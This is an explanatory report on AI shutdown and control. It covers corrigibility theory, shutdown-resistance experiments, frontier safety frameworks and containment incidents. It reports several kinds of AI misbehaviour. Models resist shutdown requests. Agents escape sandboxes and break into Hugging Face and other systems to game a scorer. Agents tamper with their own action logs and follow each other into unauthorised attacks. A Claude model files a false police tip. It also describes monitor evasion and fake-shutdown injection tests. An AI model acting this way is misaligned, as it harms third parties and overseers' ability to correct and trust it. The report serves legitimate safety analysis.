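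Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it. Some methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning rates an action by the best move available afterwards, so the rating doesn't change if a person forces a different move. A similar method called Sarsa rates an action by the move actually taken next, so interruptions distort its ratings, but a small change to the method fixes this. The results assume that the system keeps exploring every situation often enough despite the interruptions. They also cover only what the system learns about its task, so being safely interruptible gives a robot no particular reason to repair a broken off switch.

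### Agents with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to show why the shutdown problem is so hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises his version as requiring an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the button being pressed. Thornley adds that the agent should otherwise be competent, and proves three theorems about agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions.

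The conditions are roughly that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are consistent, and that it distinguishes better results from worse ones finely enough to be useful. Such an agent will rarely be exactly indifferent between running and stopping, so it will usually have a reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Patience makes this worse, because an agent that cares more about the future will sacrifice more now to secure it.

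Thornley's proposed solution is to drop the condition that the agent can compare any two outcomes. The agent would prefer more to less among runs of the same length, and have no preference between runs of different lengths. Lacking a preference differs from indifference in how the agent responds to a small bonus. Suppose an agent has no preference between earning 5 in a one-day run and 8 in a two-day run. If the 5 rises to 6, an indifferent agent would choose the shorter run, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference. It therefore doesn't need the exact compensation that utility indifference depends on.

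The agent also has no reason to resist shutdown. Blocking the button takes effort, which leaves the agent with slightly less of what it values however long it runs, and gains it only a better chance of a longer run, which it doesn't value. *The Veto Variable* notes that this design, unlike the off-switch game, doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its goal. The design does need a training method that produces these preferences and preserves them as the agent becomes more capable. Thornley and colleagues have trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, but those agents are far simpler than a frontier model.

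*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues for a looser requirement, under which agents need only comply with shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and drops the ban on agents causing a shutdown. An agent that realises it is about to cause a catastrophe should be free to ask someone to stop it. The looser requirement is easier to meet, but somebody has to specify the circumstances correctly.

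### Putting correction above the task

In 2025, computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed replacing an AI agent's single utility function with five separate scores, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their ability to switch it off, telling the truth, limiting its effects on the world, and doing its task. The task score has an upper limit, and the scores' weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a loss of deference.

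Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent know different things. Another proof extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents. It allows for small errors in learning the scores, and limits the probability of a violation rather than ruling one out. The proofs assume that developers can define all five scores and that the agent learns and follows them closely. Companies usually train frontier models in a way that blends such considerations, so it isn't clear how to apply the result to them. If an attacker has altered the agent, no general method can determine whether it is still corrigible, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, but a check over a limited number of steps is possible.

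Potham (2025) would go further and make corrigibility a model's foundational goal, so that the model does best by helping the people in charge understand, guide and modify it. The researcher Max Harms, who defended the idea in an interview with Robert Wiblin, argues that any other goal, even making the world good, gives a model a reason to resist shutdown, and that present training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources. But a model with no values except obedience would also obey someone with terrible plans. The proposal might make loss of control less likely but increase the harm a controller could do.

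All these designs need a reason for a superintelligence to accept limits it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three. The system might value accepting them, but instilling that value is itself the alignment problem. The limits might be unbreakable, but nobody has demonstrated limits that would hold a system that capable. Or the system might be too weak to break them, in which case it isn't the system people were worried about. The paper leaves open a fourth possibility, that a capable system would conclude that it should accept correction because it needs people's trust. That would be welcome, but a company could hardly rely on it before deployment.

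### Shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown tests in May 2025. A model worked through a series of simple maths problems until a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade had instructed the model to allow this. In 100 runs per model, three OpenAI models prevented the shutdown: codex-mini 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's models resisted more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro then resisted nine times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times.

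Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. In the worst case, a model prevented the shutdown 97% of the time. The ambiguous instructions seem to explain much, but not all, of the original result.

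In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer models in October 2026. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through and observed how each model responded. The recordings came from two sets of programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Using 50 tasks from each source, six wordings and ten positions, they ran 63,000 tests across the seven models. Earlier studies had left it unclear whether the shutdown request really came from the model's operator, so the researchers let the model check this with a digital signature.

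The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These figures are not comparable with Palisade's, because they include cases where a model merely asked for a delay or carried on working. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another set in which they planted a fake shutdown request in a file or database result that the model read. In the tests with the fake request, the model was supposed to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

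| Model | Did not obey a genuine request, with signature check | Did not obey a genuine request, without check | Obeyed a fake request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
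| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, recognized nearly all the fakes but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench, so what looks like resistance is probably in large part doubt about who is asking.

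In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model explained that the task had to come first, which is roughly what the coffee argument would predict. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like clumsiness. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and in about half of the SWE-bench failures the model gave no reason.

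These rates are low, but an agent that works all day may receive many requests and could ignore an important one. The tests also involved ordinary programming work, and on the two benchmarks the models' commands never ran. They provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it had much more to lose by stopping.

### Written rules

Companies write down how they want a frontier model to behave and train it accordingly, rather than building it around a formula for corrigibility. Anthropic calls its document for Claude models a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and for now to put this above its own wider ethical judgement. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not resist by lying or sabotage. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect,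 so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any violation of the code counts as a failure. The second rule covers a model that breaks a restriction to finish its task. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the models owe this duty to authorised people, and that users and operators can't override it. Sub-agents that a model delegates work to must also honour shutdown, a requirement close to the one that utility indifference failed to meet. Microsoft plans to use the final code to guide its models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

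The two companies also disagree about the moral status of the models they are trying to control. Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's, while Microsoft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. This could affect how each company treats a model's objections. Anthropic has a reason to listen to them for the model's sake, while Microsoft would have a reason to listen only if they were useful as information.

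*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* criticizes the whole method, arguing that researchers wanted a formal solution to corrigibility, didn't get one, and now write a description of the personality they hope the model will have. This description is fair, but it understates what a written rule can do. The reply to Palisade suggests that models often comply once they know which instruction takes priority, and a rule can set that priority in advance for every task. A rule also gives testers a definite standard to check a model against, and outsiders can hold the company to it.

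Writing a rule does not ensure that training will make a model follow it. The model may comply in the situations its trainers thought of but not in others, and if Soares and colleagues are right about goal-directed systems, it may have reasons to look compliant. A rule that protects "authorised people" also does not give the model a way to identify them, which is why the signature check made such a difference to Fable 5. A company that relies on the rule therefore still needs a way to stop a job from outside the model when the model does not comply.

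## Deciding what must be shown before release

Once a company has finished a model, it has strong commercial reasons to release it, so this is a bad time to start deciding how safe the model has to be. Companies write frontier safety frameworks to decide this earlier. A framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company names a risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would become serious. It then tests each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company has to put certain safeguards in place, and its leaders then decide whether they are good enough to go ahead.

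A model below every threshold is safe because it can't do the harm in question, so the company needs to know very little about its aims. Above a threshold, safety depends on the safeguards or on the model behaving well, and both are harder to establish than inability.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure it and the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

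Because of the requirement to measure, OpenAI's framework puts several of the abilities that would matter most if a model resisted people only on a second list, of "research categories", which has no High or Critical thresholds. These abilities include surviving and copying itself without help, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly in tests. The framework provides for a report on safeguards against misalignment only once a model has reached a threshold on the main list. So the rules require OpenAI to look most closely at whether people can control a model when it is already dangerous in some other way.

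Each ability on the main list has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model could reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and developing working exploits for them without human help.

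The High level mostly restricts deployment. OpenAI must protect the model from theft while developing it and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Critical level restricts development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so it must halt further development until it has.

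### One model's results

OpenAI released the model Astra in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement.

The biology result shows how much judgement goes into a rating. OpenAI ran four tests for High and set a mark for each. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the mark was 31%, a score that only about a fifth of human experts beat. Astra scored 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI counts them because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative, so OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. Astra fell short on all four current tests for Critical. For three of these, OpenAI says the mark is difficult to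 set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Tests like these give a lower limit on ability, since better tools or prompting might bring out more. OpenAI therefore sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet the company's legal duties, describes this practice. This is sensible because weak tests then lead to more safeguards instead of fewer.

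### Which version is in force

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be in force in early December 2026. The Astra system card applied the framework's cybersecurity thresholds unchanged. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, and in late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Meanwhile, it has added monitoring and security requirements through posts on its website. Outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's commitments from several places, which makes it harder to tell whether the company has broken one.

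### Thresholds for automated research and loss of control

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares the parts of these documents that relate most directly to control.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
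|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High: the model does as much for every researcher as a strong mid-career engineer working as an assistant | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical: the model fully automates AI research | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers of autonomy and ability to deceive; in the highest, monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion of human control | No set response for each tier, but no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
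| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | People rely heavily on the model, and it has wide access to sensitive systems and some ability to act alone and covertly | A risk report that assesses the danger of sabotage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams | A risk report that covers this danger and the safeguards against it |
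| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning; for models that could get past it, the response is still a research question |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The model substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any Google team working on AI | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

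OpenAI's rule on automated research has the most definite consequence, a halt, but the company may find it hard to tell when the rule applies. The framework gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level: an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, and progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for several months. At that speed, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would build about three new generations of models before the second sign was clear. OpenAI calls the second sign a "lagging indicator", so the decision to halt would have to rest on the first, which is much more a matter of opinion.

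OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control also have little force yet. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement. Both the tiers and Google DeepMind's framework identify an important turning point, when people can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning to find out whether it is evading them. Neither company has specified which safeguards would be enough after that.

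Anthropic's first threshold depends partly on how people use the model, whereas the others in the table depend mainly on what the model can do. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one. This seems right, since a system needs the opportunity to undermine control as well as the ability. However, the 2026 rewrite weakened the consequence of crossing the threshold by dropping an earlier promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. The company's main duty now is to explain itself in a risk report, which outsiders can criticise but which doesn't by itself stop the company from going ahead.

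### August 2026

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. After several days of internal tests on Astra, which was still in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also announced stricter security and monitoring, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

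In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in a web browser. Astra's training data might have included some of these flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and also found two previously unknown flaws. When experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, it again found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Based on these results, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on September 1. It also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

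Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but it must first meet a higher standard of protection. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In tests with such prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch what Astra does not refuse.

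### What a threshold can settle in advance

The August episode is partly a success for thresholds. OpenAI had described the dangerous level of ability 16 months earlier, when it believed that even its best models could not pose severe cybersecurity risks. When a model seemed to reach that level, the company could not easily argue that the result was unimportant. It announced the result within a day and delayed a valuable product, at least briefly.

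But OpenAI's framework described the danger without setting the standard a Critical model would have to meet. The company worked out that standard in a few weeks, when it already had the model, and then judged for itself that Astra met it. The framework also called for a halt to further development, but OpenAI describes pausing only the work that did not meet its new security requirements while other work on Astra continued. This may comply with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but that rule is much weaker than "halt further development" suggests.

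OpenAI had little time to do better. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and its models went from High to Critical in about six months. If the standard for Critical had been ready in February, the company could have asked outsiders to criticise it before a model was waiting for release.

The Hugging Face incident shows a different weakness. Below Critical, most of the required safeguards concern deployment, but the incident happened during internal evaluations. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards it already used for released models would have prevented it. A rule that ties safeguards to measured ability also can't help much when the measurement is too low. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model because, according to its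 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs an approach that covers training as well as deployment. One new rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Because the rule depends on how a model compares with Sol, it applies even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. It therefore covers more cases, but OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

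A threshold's definition also tends to last longer than the tests for it. The definition of Critical had not changed since 2025, but by the time of Astra's release OpenAI had retired both tests it had used to identify High cybersecurity ability, because they had become too easy. The definition also has to be interpreted. For example, it refers to "many" well-protected critical systems but doesn't say how many. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra seems reasonable on the evidence it published, but another company could have seen the same results and waited for more evidence.

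Frameworks also depend on the people who run the tests. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### A limit on superintelligence

All of these thresholds concern particular abilities. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed adding a limit on general ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal is a form of pacing, or limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. AI companies would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards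 before passing each limit.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on monitorability, or how well people can still observe and understand what a model is doing. This is a good place to start because a company that can't tell what a model is doing won't know when to correct or stop it.

OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, and in tests where it told Astra to evade the monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes as it works, so it matters how much the model can do without writing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated this with competition maths problems, using the length of problem that a model solves about half the time without written reasoning. The figure was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although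 the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI still released Astra, having found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. If monitorability is to be a limit on release, companies will have to agree on how large a decline is too large, and OpenAI's results suggest that this question is already urgent.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring general ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry.

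A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it rises as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

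perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model with an average loss of 0.5 has a perplexity of e^0.5, or about 1.65, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 1.65 equally likely tokens. The typical probability it gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) is 61%. A better model, with a loss of 0.4, has a perplexity of about 1.49 and a typical probability of 67%. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below it until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

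Perplexity has several advantages. A model can't get full marks and make the test useless, as Astra did with ExploitBench, unless it predicts every token with certainty. Developers can also calculate it during pre-training, long before they have a finished agent that might do damage. And the result is a number, which leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "many hardened real-world critical systems".

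However, a score of 1.49 doesn't show whether a model can break into a bank or hide its intentions. It also contains no information about human ability, so someone would still have to decide which score is too far beyond it. Scores are comparable only if the companies test their models on the same text and correct for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. The text would have to be new to all the models, because models are much better at predicting text they have already seen.

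Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers add a great deal of ability in post-training, and more by giving the model tools and extra time to reason. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities.

A limit on perplexity would also be easy to game, because companies would have a reason to make their models look less capable. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and rely on reinforcement learning instead, which adds ability that perplexity doesn't measure. That would make control harder, because models also learn to exploit flaws in the way developers reward them during reinforcement learning. These problems seem serious enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but it could still be useful as an early warning alongside tests of what finished models can do.

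The proposal leaves out the parts that would make it binding. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point, but it is accurate for now, because no company could break a limit that has no number. OpenAI argues for common rules on the grounds that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. This makes the lack of an enforcer particularly serious, because cautious companies would still fall behind if their competitors could ignore the limit.

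## Keeping a model contained during training and testing

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking.

During training and testing, developers rely heavily on containment, the technical barriers that limit what a model can reach. The usual barrier is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives OpenAI's reasons why it now controls research especially tightly. Models in research have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers also sometimes use larger set-ups than customers get, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.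 Training also produces huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its released models have, to see what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

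The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some were impossible. Agents that were stuck got past the barriers, reached the internet and began to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

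OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet and exchanging messages during training. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, but the people who handled the outage did not know about the messages. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI began to investigate only on July 19, when an automated alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials. The company connected this activity to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

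OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert, so it had not lost control in the strict sense. But the agents had regained internet access by July 8, and for 11 days nobody with the authority to stop them understood what they were doing.

### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

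The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's explanation puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. Under either explanation, the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend.

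Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage quickly joined in, though a few refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then did so when another agent told it to. Agents that take orders from each other can therefore escape human direction without resisting a person. The models in the tests with fake shutdown requests also had trouble telling who had the authority to instruct them.

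The three researchers also found that agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The changes were small and seem to have been aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people, but people rely on the same records to find out what happened.

OpenAI blames the training and missing safeguards. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had rewarded some of the cheating. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. In a later test, running a model with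 the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and looked mainly at July 7 to 13. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster or the company's investigation, so the explanation of why OpenAI took so long to notice comes only from OpenAI.

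### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has had containment failures of its own, some of which it found months later. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

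The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem when it tested another Claude model, Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

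On October 9, Anthropic disclosed some milder incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Most of the incidents involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents had done much the same on impossible tasks.

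The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

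The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. But the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the tip had looked more plausible, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone warned them.

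Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, it will keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Checking the monitoring first is sensible, but it makes the tests less realistic. Customers will use these models on the live web, and Anthropic will know less about how they behave there.

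### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI barred its most capable models from any research cluster job that could run code or use internet tools. It then let jobs resume one at a time as they met new security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller runs.

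A smaller breach followed on September 20, when an agent working on a search task during training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It still took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added further blocks in two independent layers.

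This time the company found out within minutes, compared with days in July, but stopping the job took longer than finding out. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, but this limit applied only to the most serious alerts.

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without a live internet connection. It uses several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through them. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically and the security team gets an alert.

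People can also stop any research job through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off output at the source, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system itself fails, output stops too. That is the right way for it to fail, because an agent could then gain nothing by disabling it. The system also doesn't depend on the model complying with a shutdown command, which none of the designs for corrigibility can yet ensure.

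Disclosure also needs time limits, because outsiders can't protect themselves from an incident they haven't heard about. OpenAI's policy is to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it did harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree. A fixed deadline would leave less to the company's judgement, but its effect would depend largely on when it started. If it ran from discovery, it would not press the company to look harder for incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident two days after the alert, but more than seven weeks after an employee first saw a warning sign.

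### A delay budget

A stop within 35 seconds sounds fast, but the agent keeps working until someone decides to use it. Suppose that monitors take 300 seconds to detect a problem, a person takes 600 seconds to decide what to do, and the stop takes 35 seconds. If the agent acts every 3 seconds, the number of actions it takes first is

(300 + 600 + 35) / 3 = 935 / 3 ≈ 312.

About 12 of these actions happen during the stop, compared with 200 during the human decision. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35-second stop time to zero, but in this case speeding up the decision would help far more. The table applies the same rate of one action every 3 seconds to other delays.

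| Case | Time until output stops | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 15 min 35 s | 312 |
| The same, with an automatic stop and no human decision | 5 min 35 s | 112 |
| OpenAI's August limits (30 minutes to alert, 30 to decide), with a 35-second stop | 60 min 35 s | 1,212 |
| The breach of September 20 | At least 2.5 hours | At least 3,000 |

The numbers also grow with the number of agents. At this rate, 700 agents, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would take about 218,000 actions in the first case.

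Automatic stops save time, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI aims to eventually have severe problems trigger a shutdown without any human decision. This seems reasonable during training, when a false alarm delays the company but missing a real problem may do much greater harm to others.

Whether 312 actions are too many depends on how quickly an agent can do damage. OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers, so even an hour's delay would have been short enough if the monitors had been running. But the false murder tip took only one submission, so stopping the agent afterwards could not have prevented it.

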